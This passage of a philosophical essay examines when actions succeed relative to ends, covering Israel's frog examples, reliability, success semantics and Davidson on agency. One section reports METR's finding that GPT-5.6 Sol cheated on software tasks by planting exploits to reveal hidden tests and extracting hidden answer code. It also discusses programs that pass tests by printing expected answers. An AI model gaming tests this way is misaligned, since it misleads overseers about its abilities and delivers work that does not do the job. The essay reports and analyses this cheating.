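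The same push can succeed relative to one person's end and fail relative to another's. Suppose a visitor pushes the bell at a friend's flat to be let in, while a burglar across the street wants to know whether the flat is empty. If nobody answers, her push fails relative to her end but succeeds relative to the burglar's, even though she has never heard of him.

Engineers routinely assign ends to machines from outside. Kaelbling (1988), in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, presents a formalism in which a programmer specifies what an agent is to do by writing rules for reducing goals, which a compiler turns into a fast parallel program. We can judge the machine's movements by the programmer's goals even if nothing in the running program represents them. Shepherd (2021), in *The Shape of Agency*, notes that engineers and biologists model many systems in terms of goal-states and the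 processes that drive the systems towards them, and that such a system may not be an agent.

Because we can assign an end so easily, every execution that has any results succeeds relative to some end. A man who throws a stone into a lake can say afterwards that he was aiming at the spot where it landed. Calling an execution a success is informative only if we have some reason for choosing the end other than how things turned out.

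### Henry and George

Israel's appendix to the report by Moore and Israel gives a case where the choice of end is hard. Kermit the frog sees a fly, Henry, buzzing to his right. Kermit's tongue takes about a tenth of a second to respond, and in that time Henry drops to the ground while another fly, George, zips in from farther away. Kermit catches George.

Kermit's strike fails relative to the end of eating Henry but succeeds relative to the end of eating a fly. Israel relates these two ends through his distinction between meaning and content. Kermit's hunger has the same meaning on every occasion, roughly that he eat a fly, but when Henry is in view, its content is that he eat Henry. Israel concludes that Kermit did not get what he wanted in the circumstances, but asks "why should Kermit care?", since he is no longer hungry.

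One way to tell how specific an end is would be to see whether the agent keeps looking after getting a substitute. A woman who has lost her wedding ring and finds a similar one keeps searching when she sees the wrong engraving, so her end was to find that particular ring. A woman who wants a taxi gets into whichever one stops, even if she was waving at the one in front. Kermit swallows George and does not go back for Henry, which suggests that his end was only to eat a fly.

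This test works only if the agent can tell the substitute from the original. A man who walks off with a stranger's umbrella stops looking for his own only because he hasn't noticed the mistake, and we can ask what he would do if he noticed. We probably can't ask this about Kermit, since on Israel's account any other fly moving in the same way might have put him in an indistinguishable state.

Israel also imagines frogs that track one fly for a while, even when the fly is out of sight. Such a frog would need a state that identifies the fly now in front of it with the one it saw earlier. If the frog then ignored George and waited for Henry, we would have good reason to attribute to it the more specific end of catching Henry.

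Ends can also be more general than eating a fly. Israel traces the frog's need for flies to its need for food, then to its need to stay alive, and finally to its contribution to the gene pool. If George has just flown through a cloud of insecticide, the catch may succeed relative to eating a fly but fail relative to staying alive.

Some people say that a frog is only after small dark moving dots, in which case a frog that swallows a lead pellet has succeeded. Israel thinks this is backwards, because in a frog's normal surroundings flies cause the pattern on its eyes, and it is after the flies. That seems right if we want to explain why frogs with this reflex survive. A physiologist who only wants to predict the next strike may do better to describe the frog as after dots.

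Success relative to a specific end usually brings success relative to a more general one. If Kermit had caught Henry, he would have caught a fly. But Elgesem's logic of agency allows for exceptions, since what an agent brings about can entail things that she does not bring about. Suppose a woman switches on the hall light when the bedroom light is already on. The hall light being on entails that at least one light in the house is on, but that was already true. She has succeeded relative to the end of the hall light being on, but not relative to the more general end of at least one light being on.

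### One occasion and many

Kermit needed only one catch. A gardener who wants a frog to keep down the flies in a greenhouse cares about how often its strikes work. The *reliability* of a movement *M* for an end *E* is the probability that an execution of *M* succeeds, taken over some range of circumstances:

Rel(*M*, *E*) = Σ *P*(*c*) × *S*(*M*, *E*, *c*)

The sum runs over the circumstances in the range. *P*(*c*) is the probability of circumstances *c*, and *S* is 1 if executing *M* in *c* succeeds relative to *E* and 0 if it fails.

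The number depends heavily on the range. Shepherd mentions advice that a basketball player who wants to make 40 per cent of three-point shots in games, which is a very good rate, should make 80 out of 100 alone in the gym. The player and the end are the same in both places, but in the gym nobody is trying to block the shot.

For Shepherd, an agent has control over her behaviour if the behaviour repeatedly and flexibly matches her plans in circumstances that we have to specify carefully. Success on one occasion requires much less, since a beginner can score from the halfway line by luck with her only shot. Control also doesn't guarantee success, because even the best shooter in the league can miss.

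The planning research in Moore and Israel sets a very strict standard of reliability. When an incomplete description of the starting state fits several states, the plan must be guaranteed to reach the goal from all of them. Suppose the visitor wants to let her friend know she is there but can't tell whether the wire is intact. Pressing the button does not meet the standard, but pressing it and then knocking loudly does, provided that her friend is at home and can hear a knock in every state she has to allow for.

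### Trying again

Suppose a robot's gripper succeeds in picking up a part on 80 per cent of its tries. If the tries are independent, so that one failure doesn't change the chance of another, the chance of two failures in a row is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the chance of three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008. The gripper therefore has a 96 per cent chance of picking up the part within two tries and a 99.2 per cent chance within three.

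The 80 per cent figure does not by itself show that the tries are independent. Suppose the gripper always picks up dry parts and never picks up oily ones, and one part in five is oily. It would still succeed on 80 per cent of first tries, but trying again with a part it had failed to pick up would always fail.

A failed try can also make later tries impossible. Suppose half of all failures knock the part off the table and out of reach. The gripper then gets a second try only 10 per cent of the time, and its chance of success within three tries is:

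0.8 + (0.1 × 0.8) + (0.1² × 0.8) = 0.888

However many tries we allow, the chance never rises above eight in nine.

Planning researchers classify plans by whether they can get stuck in this way. Each action may have several possible outcomes, and the plan specifies what to do after each. A *weak* solution reaches the goal on at least one possible course of events. A *strong* solution reaches it on every possible course of events, within a fixed number of steps. A *strong cyclic* solution may repeat itself, but it never leads to a state from which it can no longer reach the goal.

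"Keep trying until you have the part" is a strong cyclic solution if a failed try leaves the part where it was. It is not a strong solution, because no number of tries is guaranteed to succeed, but if the tries are independent, the chance of failing forever is zero. If a failed try can knock the part off the table, the same instruction is only a weak solution. "Try up to three times" is also only a weak solution, even when it works 99.2 per cent of the time. A plan that works once in a million attempts is a weak solution too, so anyone choosing between weak solutions needs to know how likely each is to work.

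More tries help when one success is enough, but if the gripper has to pick up five parts in a row, its chance falls to 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. Some measures of AI systems require this kind of consistency. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) relays OpenAI's claim that its model GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a test on spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five independent attempts. The share it answered correctly at least once can't be lower and may be much higher.

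The ends discussed so far are states to reach. Other ends are states to maintain, such as a warm room or a part held in the gripper. A planner can handle either kind, by making a goal true or by preventing it from becoming false. But the longer an agent has to maintain a state, the harder it is to succeed. If the gripper has a 99.2 per cent chance of holding the part through any given minute, independently of the other minutes, its chance of holding it for an hour is 0.992⁶⁰, or about 62 per cent. If it drops the part after fifty minutes, it can pick it up again, but it has already failed to hold it for the hour.

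### Ends with restrictions

An execution succeeds relative to an end *under restrictions* if the end is among its results and the agent violates none of the restrictions in bringing it about. For example, a visitor may want to be let in without waking the baby. If she gets in but wakes the baby, she succeeds relative to getting in, but not relative to getting in under the restriction.

The restriction differs from a further end of keeping the baby asleep, because the visitor can respect it even if the baby wakes. Suppose a passing lorry wakes the baby just before she taps on the window and her friend lets her in. The baby has not stayed asleep, but the visitor has respected the restriction, because she didn't wake the baby. A restriction also gives her nothing to do by itself, since she could respect this one by staying at home.

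Restrictions on side effects or on the finished product are often easy to check. IBTimes UK describes a legal benchmark whose main measure gives no credit for work that contains a serious factual mistake, such as a made-up citation.

Success is harder to judge when the means are restricted. Suppose two students hand in the same correct proof, word for word, but one copied it from the answer book. If the rules forbid copying, only the other student has succeeded. An examiner can't tell which one that is by reading the proofs, so she has to find out how each student produced theirs.

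### A measurement that depends on what counts as success

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. It summarises such tests with a *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete in half of its attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a human would need for the task, not the time the model runs.

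To calculate the horizon, METR measures how often the model succeeds at each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, a method that Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, describes and criticises. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon and *b* measures how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, we can write the probability of success as:

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

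When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. Requiring a higher success rate can greatly shorten the horizon. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same kind of set-up. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task as expected. In some cases the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate of the horizon depended on what METR did with these runs:

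| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several informative long tasks. The highest figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. METR judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its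 conclusions.

The cheating runs count as failures if success requires keeping to the restrictions, and as successes if it doesn't. METR wanted to know what the model is capable of, and neither count measures that directly. When the model extracts the answer, we don't learn whether it could have solved the task within the rules, just as we don't learn whether a student who copies a proof could have worked it out herself. Counting the run as a failure may understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. Discarding such runs also overstates it if the model cheats mainly on tasks it would otherwise fail, because those failures are then left out.

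METR published further measurements on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of these tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and do not show which estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was closest.

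### The end as written and the end in mind

A householder leaves a note asking her plumber to stop the kitchen tap from dripping. He turns off the water to the whole house. The tap has stopped dripping, so he has succeeded relative to the end as she wrote it. But she wanted a working tap that doesn't drip, and relative to that end he has failed.

She could have added "without turning off the water", but then he might have removed the tap and capped the pipe. She can't list every unwelcome way of stopping a drip, just as McCarthy couldn't list everything that might prevent a rowing boat from crossing a river. People leave most of their restrictions unstated and rely on plumbers to know that a tap should still supply water after it is fixed.

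The hidden tests in a software task are like the householder's note. Their author wants a program that works on every input, but the tests can check only some inputs. A program that just prints the expected answers passes the tests and is useless on any other input. It succeeds relative to the end as written but fails relative to the end the tests' author had in mind, even if nobody remembered to forbid it. METR believes that the exact wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions may narrow the gap between the two ends.

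The opposite can happen too. In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR's researchers acknowledge that automatic scoring limits the format of solutions. If a program accepts only digits, someone who answers "forty-two" fails the test, even though she may have given its author exactly the information he wanted.

Sometimes the author has no precise end in mind. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use well-defined tasks with easily verified answers. In real workplaces, goals may change during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the work well. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks, and that extrapolations from such tests greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI systems can complete.

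People can instead judge the results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November tests included a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and no model met its standard for employees.

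Human judges can take account of unwritten requirements, but work can still win their approval without achieving its end. A manager who asks for an accurate report may approve one and later discover that its figures are wrong. The report succeeded relative to the end of winning her approval, but it was already inaccurate when she approved it.

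## What an agent's beliefs contribute to its success

Whether a movement succeeds relative to an end does not depend on what the agent believes. Still, someone who thrust a knife at random would be unlikely to stab the right man. In the story by Israel and colleagues, Brutus makes a movement that suits the circumstances because he has seen where Caesar is standing.

### The familiar schema

Israel's appendix to the report by Moore and Israel sums up the common-sense theory of rational action in a schema with two parts. For an agent *a*, a belief that *p*, a desire that *q* and an action *A*:

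1. *a*'s believing that *p* and desiring that *q* cause *a* to do *A*.
2. If *p* were true, *a*'s doing *A* would bring it about that *q*, or make it more likely.

The first part of the schema gives the cause of the action, and the second shows why the action made sense. Brutus's beliefs about Caesar and his desire to kill him cause the stabbing, and the stabbing would kill Caesar if those beliefs were true. The second part can hold even when a belief is false, so the schema also explains why someone stabs at a place where Caesar is not.

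Israel objects to how philosophers usually read the schema, with *A* standing for an action such as kissing the Blarney Stone, and *p* and *q* for propositions. A proposition is what a person believes or says, and people in different places can believe the same one. Israel thinks this reading conflicts with two assumptions that common sense also makes. One is that members of a species behave in roughly similar ways when in similar mental states. The other is that they are well designed, in that their beliefs and desires usually cause behaviour that would get them what they want if the beliefs were true.

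### The bomb in room EK268

Suppose David Israel is in room EK268 at SRI International in Menlo Park at 1:45 p.m. on 31 May 1986, and a bomb will go off in that room at 1:50. Several people believe both propositions and want to save him. A colleague in the corridor should open the door and shout, a friend in New York should call him, and Israel should leave. But if he has forgotten which room he is in, he can believe both propositions and stay in his chair.

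These people share a belief and a desire, but no single movement is right for all of them. If the belief and desire caused them all to make the same movement, that movement would be useless for most of them, contrary to the assumption of good design. If they make different movements, their shared belief and desire do not explain why one shouts and another telephones. Israel concludes that we cannot explain or predict behaviour just by listing the propositions that agents believe and desire.

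Kermit the frog has the same problem. He could have an accurate record of the latitude and longitude of Henry, a fly, at a given Greenwich Mean Time and still not know which way to turn his head. He needs a state that means, roughly, "there is a fly to the right". If Prince were in the same state, it would concern a different fly, and so a different proposition, but the same movement would be correct.

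Israel therefore revises the schema:

1. *a* is in a mental state that, in circumstances *c*₁, amounts to believing that *p* and desiring that *q*. This state causes *a* to execute a movement *M*, which in circumstances *c*₂ amounts to doing *A*.
2. If *p* were true in *c*₁, *a*'s doing *A* in *c*₂ would bring it about that *q*, or make it more likely.

Under the psychological law, a type of state leads to a type of movement. The circumstances *c*₁ determine what the agent believes, and *c*₂ determine what it does. The belief and the action can involve different objects, as when Kermit aims at Henry and catches George.

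Israel uses the example of a map to explain how people manage to use impersonal information. A woman in Palo Alto wants to walk to Mountain View but doesn't know where she is. Her map has no directions marked on it. It carries the same information whoever holds it, and by itself it can't get her to start walking. She finds the symbol for a distinctive building in front of her and turns the map until it lines up with the street. Now she can think "it's that way, straight ahead", and start walking. In room EK268, Israel could similarly read the number on the door and look at his watch.

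### What the agent need not represent

A movement's success can depend on many facts that the agent's mental state doesn't need to represent. Whether something is to the right depends partly on which way up the viewer is. If Kermit hung upside down, facing the same way, a fly that had been on his right would be on his left. But Kermit's state doesn't need a component for being upright, because frogs on Earth are nearly always upright. A frog designed for life in space would need one. The state also doesn't need to represent Kermit himself or the place he is in, because it guides the frog that has it, wherever he is.

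Perry rejects the idea that an agent's beliefs cover everything on which its success depends. If every failure came from a false belief, every success would require the corresponding true belief. Anyone who reaches for a glass of water, even someone who has never heard of gravity, would then have to believe that gravity has its usual strength. Perry thinks the word "belief" would lose most of its meaning if we used it so freely.

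The two frogs with different tongues show how an agent can succeed without such a belief. If frogs can see how far away things are, as Israel supposes at this point, then Prince sees correctly how far away Dick is but still misses by an inch because his tongue is too short. We could blame a false belief about his tongue, but we could also imagine that the same sight makes short-tongued frogs crane their necks forward an inch before striking. Such a frog would catch the fly without any belief about its tongue. Similarly, an engineer can allow for the length of a robot's arm in the program that controls it.

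An agent can also be sensitive to trouble without believing beforehand that there is none. Israel imagines an animal for which a failed attack wastes a lot of energy, such as a big cat that has to sprint after its prey. Such an animal would be well designed if it assumed that it had seen prey unless something was wrong, and if unusual conditions stopped the attack. It wouldn't need a separate belief ruling out each possible abnormality.

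Israel thinks this kind of design can accommodate stable features of the environment, facts about the agent's body and what the agent can currently perceive, but not the fact that Henry was near a particular hydrangea this morning. To use that fact in the afternoon, Kermit would have to store it and then relate it to where he was.

### Defining truth by success

*Success semantics* uses the success of actions to explain what makes a belief true or false, whereas the discussion so far has used truth to help explain success. The idea comes from a passage in Frank Ramsey's "Facts and Propositions" (1927), which Nanay (2012) quotes in *Success semantics*. Ramsey discusses a chicken that takes a certain kind of caterpillar to be poisonous. Avoiding them is "useful if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous". If they are harmless, the chicken misses food it could have eaten. Ramsey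 suggests that we might call any set of actions a belief that *p* if *p* is necessary and sufficient for those actions to be useful.

J. T. Whyte turned this suggestion into a general theory in 1990. On his definition, a belief's truth condition is what guarantees that the action it would cause, together with any desire, fulfils that desire. Suppose a woman believes that the cookies are in the cupboard. If she wants to eat one, she opens the cupboard and takes it. If she wants to throw them away, she empties the cupboard into the bin. We can set out the reasoning in steps:

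1. A belief combines with a desire to cause an action.
2. The action succeeds if it fulfils the desire.
3. The same belief would combine with different desires to cause different actions.
4. There is a condition that guarantees the success of all these actions, whatever the desire.
5. A belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees the success of the actions it would cause.
6. So if the cookies' being in the cupboard is what guarantees the success of all the actions her belief would cause, her belief is true if and only if the cookies are in the cupboard.

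The fifth step is distinctive. Success semantics is supposed to explain why a certain state of the woman's brain is a belief about cookies in the first place. It is attractive partly because it could do the same for a chicken, which has no language. The fifth step isn't a definition of truth, as Dokic and Engel (2004) point out in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*. Everyone can agree that the belief that the cookies are in the cupboard is true if and only if they are there.

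The theory needs the weakest condition that guarantees success, because stronger conditions guarantee it too. If the cookies' being in the cupboard guarantees success, so does their being there on a Tuesday, but her belief isn't about Tuesday. Ramsey's phrase "necessary and sufficient" avoids this problem. A planning program computes the same weakest condition when it reasons backwards from a goal.

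The definition also assumes that the woman is sure. *Success Semantics and Partial Belief* (2014) describes Ida, who is only 50 per cent confident that *p*. She accepts a bet that pays her $500 if *p* is false and otherwise costs her nothing. Her action brings her money if *p* is false, but her partial belief is a belief that *p*. Dokic and Engel reply that the content of her partial belief is what would guarantee the success of her actions if she fully believed it. This seems right for Ida, who would not expect to gain from the bet if she were certain that *p*. In other cases, becoming certain might also change a person's other beliefs, making it harder to say which actions to consider.

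### Other beliefs and unexpected obstacles

The fourth step has attracted most of the criticism. Even if the woman is right about the cookies, she may be wrong about where the cupboard is. As the philosopher Simon Blackburn has stressed, a person's other false beliefs can misdirect what she does.

Defenders of success semantics usually reply that we can separate the contributions of different beliefs by comparing many actions, much like solving simultaneous equations. Suppose a belief about cookies combines with one set of beliefs to cause one action and with another set to cause a second action. The content of the belief about cookies is what it contributes to the success of both actions.

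Robert Brandom raised a harder objection in 1994. Even if all the woman's beliefs are true, she may fail because she doesn't know that someone has locked the cupboard. Her walking up to it shows only that she didn't believe it was locked, not that she falsely believed it was unlocked. She also can't have considered all of the indefinitely many things that could go wrong.

Whyte answers that anyone who acts also has a single, general belief that nothing will get in the way. Nanay argues that this doesn't help. If that belief is defined as whatever people need to believe to be motivated, it is too weak to guarantee success. People often try things they think may fail, so they need at most to believe that the action has a chance, and the truth of that belief guarantees only a chance. If it is instead defined as whatever belief would guarantee success when added to the others, then the claim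 that true beliefs guarantee success is empty, because it is true by definition.

Dokic and Engel propose instead that beliefs about obstacles are implicit. When a woman successfully drinks from a flask, her experience would justify her in believing that the cap wasn't stuck, even if she never thinks about the cap. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, objects that this proposal works only when she succeeds. If she fails to get a drink, the theory has to explain her failure by a false belief that there was no obstacle, but her experience hardly justifies that belief.

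González de Prado Salas thinks that Nanay is too quick to call Whyte's theory empty, since we could still learn something by comparing different actions. But he doubts that the comparison can remove all the obstacles from a belief's content. In his main example, someone believes that the water in a pot is boiling. She might cook pasta in it or use it to set the 100-degree mark on a thermometer. Let *p* mean that the water is boiling, *f* that the pasta is fresh, *s* that the water isn't too salty and *n* that the air pressure is normal. Ignoring other obstacles, the two actions succeed under these conditions:

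Cooking the pasta: *p* ∧ *f* ∧ *n*

Marking the thermometer: *p* ∧ *s* ∧ *n*

What both actions require is:

*p* ∧ *n* ∧ (*f* ∨ *s*)

Neither the freshness of the pasta nor the lack of salt is now required by itself, but normal air pressure still is, so the theory would make her belief that the water is boiling partly a belief about air pressure. We could remove this condition, *n*, by adding an action that doesn't depend on it, such as betting a friend that the water is boiling. But something else, such as someone knocking over the pot, might interfere with all three actions.

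An agent with enough different actions might eventually eliminate every obstacle, but real agents do only a limited number of things because of any one belief, and a chicken does very few. González de Prado Salas also mentions people in the eleventh century, who could hardly have imagined doing anything with a chair without gravity. If everything they were disposed to do with chairs needed gravity, their beliefs about chairs would all be partly about gravity. Perry objected to much the same consequence in the glass of water case.

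Two later versions of the theory drop the guarantee. Blackburn holds that when an action based on a belief succeeds, and not by accident, the success is partly due to what the belief is about, so he can accept that a person with true beliefs may fail. But when a bird catches an insect, both the air and the insect help explain its success, and González de Prado Salas argues that which of these we mention depends on our interests. A student of flight might mention the air, although the bird presumably represents only the insect. The same difficulty arose in distinguishing a cause from its background conditions.

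Nanay applies the theory only to the states that directly guide a movement, which he calls *pragmatic representations*. To pick up an apple, a person has to represent its position, size and weight in a way that guides her hand. If she gets these right, she is more likely to succeed, whatever else she believes, though she could still fail, for example if the apple exploded when she touched it.

Nanay argues that such representations aren't beliefs. Suppose people put on goggles that shift everything they see to the left and then throw a ball at a basket. They miss at first, then learn to hit it. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they readjust. Nanay says their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same while they readjust, so something else must be guiding their throws.

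Nanay's version suits frogs well, since it needs only a connection between a perceptual state and a movement. But on his definition, a representation is about whatever condition makes success more likely. An attempt to pick up an apple is more likely to succeed if the apple isn't glued to the table, yet it isn't obvious that the state guiding the hand represents anything about glue. González de Prado Salas also thinks that unnoticed obstacles are still a problem for this version.

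It seems better to say, as Perry and Israel do, that true beliefs lead to success only in suitable circumstances. But we then need to say which circumstances are suitable without just choosing those in which the agent succeeds. For a frog, we might choose the circumstances to which its species has adapted, but we can't use evolution to decide whether suitable circumstances include a cupboard being unlocked.

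### Desires that already have a content

Success semantics can't let an observer choose the end. When the visitor rings the bell and nobody answers, her push succeeds relative to the burglar's end, but that doesn't help determine what she believed. The theory has to measure her actions against her own desires, which leads to the charge of circularity.

Suppose a woman opens a cupboard. She may want cookies and believe they are in there, or want tea and believe it is in there. We could tell which belief she has if we knew what she wanted. But the obvious way to define a desire for tea is as a state that causes behaviour that would get her tea if her beliefs were true. This defines desire in terms of belief, so defining belief in terms of desire would be circular.

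Whyte tried to escape the circle by starting with some basic desires. As Shojaeenejad explains in *Success Semantics* (2017), Whyte proposed that a basic desire is for whatever would both make the desire go away and make the agent more likely to repeat the behaviour that got rid of it. If eating chocolate would have both effects, the desire is for chocolate. But a perfect imitation would have the same effects, even if the person wanted real chocolate.

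Whyte therefore required that the result keep satisfying the desire however much the person's perception improved. But if her palate became far more sensitive, she might no longer enjoy the ordinary chocolate she likes now, and we need to know what she wants before we can say which improvements are relevant.

Shojaeenejad starts instead from desires for sensations, such as a chocolate-like taste. An imitation that tastes right satisfies such a desire, whatever the person believes she is eating. The theory can then define a first set of beliefs by how they combine with these desires, use those beliefs to define more complicated desires, such as a desire for real chocolate, and continue in the same way. This avoids the circularity, but only for creatures that have sensations and learn from what satisfies them. The theory's implications for a frog whose strike is a fixed reflex are less clear.

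A biological account could cover the frog. Israel suggests that purpose is more basic than belief or desire, and that we can understand a frog's states through the needs they serve. Some defenders of success semantics also use biological functions to explain what desires are for. Dokic and Engel disagree because they don't think we can explain the content of desires independently of beliefs.

### Being right and getting what one wants

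González de Prado Salas gives an example of an action that fails even though the agent's belief is true. A man correctly believes that he poured water into his flask. When he is thirsty, he reasonably tries to drink from it, but the water has leaked out through a hole he hasn't noticed, so he gets nothing to drink.

In another of his examples, someone succeeds because of a false belief. A woman wants to catch a train that leaves at four. She thinks it leaves at five, but her watch is an hour fast. She arrives on the platform just before five by her watch, when it is actually just before four, and catches the train.

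Whyte can accept this example, and so can Dokic and Engel, because they claim only that a belief must be true if *all* the actions it might lead to are to succeed. If the woman tells a friend whose watch is right that the train leaves at five, the friend will miss the train.

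## Lucky successes, mistakes and side effects

The woman with the fast watch caught the train she meant to catch, but only because one error cancelled another. People also bring about results they never considered, results they mistook for something else, and results they foresaw but didn't want. All of these count as accomplishments because they follow from what the agent did in the circumstances, but they differ in how they relate to what the agent had in mind.

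### The switch and the prowler

In Davidson's example, a man comes home and flips a light switch, which lights the room and alerts a prowler outside. He lights the room intentionally, but he doesn't alert the prowler intentionally, because he has no idea that anyone is there. Davidson explains the difference by the *primary reason* for an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a primary reason consists of a desire that expresses the agent's end and a belief about how the action will achieve it, and the two together must cause the action. The man wants to light the room and believes that flipping the switch will do it, and neither the desire nor the belief concerns a prowler.

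Alerting the prowler is an unforeseen side effect. Suppose instead that the man saw the prowler from the path and knows that the light will scare him off. The man is glad of this, but he flips the switch only because he wants to find his keys. Davidson used cases like this to argue that reasons are causes. Larry may want both a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, and believe that he can get either at Gus the Barber. If he goes there for the haircut, Davidson says, the only way to explain why his desire for the soda wasn't his reason is to say that it didn't cause him to go.

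Some of Davidson's opponents distinguish the reasons by asking what the agent would have done without each one. If Mary would have eaten her asparagus even if it hadn't been delicious, but not if it hadn't been healthy, she ate it for her health. We can similarly ask whether the man would have flipped the switch if his keys had been in his hand. This test is useful in practice, but it doesn't always give an answer. A man who would have flipped the switch for either reason alone may still have acted on only one of them, just as Brutus killed Caesar even though Cassius was ready to.

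### Known costs and wrong objects

Gilbert Harman described a sniper who fires at a soldier, knowing that the shot will alert the enemy. He kills the soldier intentionally, but it is less clear whether he alerts the enemy intentionally. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, whose account Shepherd discusses, think he alerts them neither intentionally nor unintentionally. He isn't aiming to alert them, but he doesn't do it unknowingly, inadvertently or accidentally either. Shepherd agrees that the sniper doesn't do it intentionally, because it was not part of his plan. Shepherd would be content to say that the sniper knowingly caused it, since we can blame people for what they knowingly cause as well as for what they do intentionally.

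We can often distinguish an end from a known side effect by asking what would count as a failure. Suppose the wind kept the enemy from hearing the shot. Harman's sniper would be relieved, but a sniper who fired to draw the enemy out of a village would have failed and would have to fire again.

Kelley's *A Control Theory of Action* is instead about actions that succeed by the agent's own lights, a wider class than intentional actions. If someone bombs an ammunition plant and foresees that civilians will die, she counts causing those deaths as an action of this wider kind, because she thinks the bomber in a sense sees the deaths as something to bring about. This is hard to accept on her own terms. If the civilians had left the day before, the bomber would not have failed at anything, so their deaths are hardly a success by his lights.

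A mistake differs from a side effect because the agent has a false belief about the thing he is acting on. Shepherd's young son once grabbed a sweet from his father's hand and ate it, thinking it was cherry when it was cola. The boy intentionally ate the sweet his father was holding, but he didn't intentionally eat a cola sweet, although it was the same sweet. Kermit's case, in which he catches the wrong fly, is similar, except that he may not have cared which fly he caught.

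The boy moved exactly as he meant to, but in other cases the agent's beliefs are correct and the movement goes wrong. For example, a man in a lift knows that the button for his floor is marked 3, but his finger lands on 4. Anscombe, borrowing a phrase from Aristotle, says that here "the mistake is in the performance". Telling the boy the flavour would have prevented his mistake, but the man in the lift already knows which button to press.

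### Davidson's test of agency

The man who flipped the switch did alert the prowler, even though he didn't mean to. Davidson proposed that a person is the agent of an event if and only if he did it intentionally under some description. The man flipped the switch intentionally. Davidson holds that flipping the switch and alerting the prowler are one action under two descriptions, so by this test the man is the agent of both.

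Davidson gives the example of a man who spills his coffee. He may do it on purpose. He may also empty the cup on purpose, thinking it contains tea. In that case he doesn't spill the coffee intentionally, but he does intentionally spill what is in the cup, so the spilling is still his action. If someone jogs his hand, he does nothing intentionally that we could also describe as spilling the coffee, so he is not the agent of the spill.

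The test makes agency narrower than accomplishment in the broad sense. The visitor whose sneeze wakes the baby isn't the agent of the baby's waking, because she did not sneeze intentionally under any description. The test also handles failures well. Kelley, who uses descriptions in a similar way, says that a player who misses a free throw has acted under the description "attempting a free throw", but not under "missing a free throw". Similarly, someone who unintentionally insults a friend has acted under the description of saying certain words.

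The test relies on the word "intentionally", so it doesn't explain agency in terms of anything simpler. In *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) says the request for an analysis of agency "goes unanswered" in the essay where he presented the test.

Many critics have thought the test too narrow. Brian O'Shaughnessy gives the example of a person who moves his toes while reading a book. He isn't moving them for a reason and may not have noticed the movement, but it isn't a spasm. O'Shaughnessy concludes that it is an action but is not intentional under any description. Hyman's longer list includes ducking to avoid a blow, saying "you know" every few words, and murmuring in one's sleep.

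Shepherd replies that each of these movements is either intentional or not an action, depending on where it comes from. He twitches a good deal while writing. Some twitches come from his own urge to move, and he counts these as trivial intentional actions. Others may come from noise in his motor cortex, and he doesn't count these as actions. This preserves the link between action and intention, but if a twitch that comes from vague unease is intentional, then calling something intentional no longer implies that the agent had a purpose he could state, or that he knew what he was doing.

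In 1978, Frankfurt raised another objection, using the example of a walking spider. If a boy ties strings to the spider's legs and pulls them, the legs may move just as they do when it walks, but the spider isn't moving them. Frankfurt argues that a person's raising her arm differs in the same way from her arm's merely going up. If so, nothing that spiders lack can explain the difference. Frankfurt assumes that spiders lack intentions and reasons, so he concludes that Davidson's test picks out a special feature of human action, not what makes something an action.

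The lecture notes *Mind and Reality* question whether we can be sure that spiders lack intentions, citing a survey of spider cognition by Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross. Some jumping spiders reach their prey by long detours on which they lose sight of it, which at least looks like following a plan. But this defends Davidson only if all spiders that walk have intentions, and the argument against him would work just as well with a simpler animal.

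Davidson's defenders can also say that the spider is active in a weaker sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes involuntary behaviour, goal-directed activity such as the spider's, intentional action, and the autonomous action of self-conscious human beings. This seems their best reply, but it requires them to give up the claim that the test applies to agents in general. The test identifies which of the things a person did were her actions, provided she was already acting intentionally.

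### The climber's nerves

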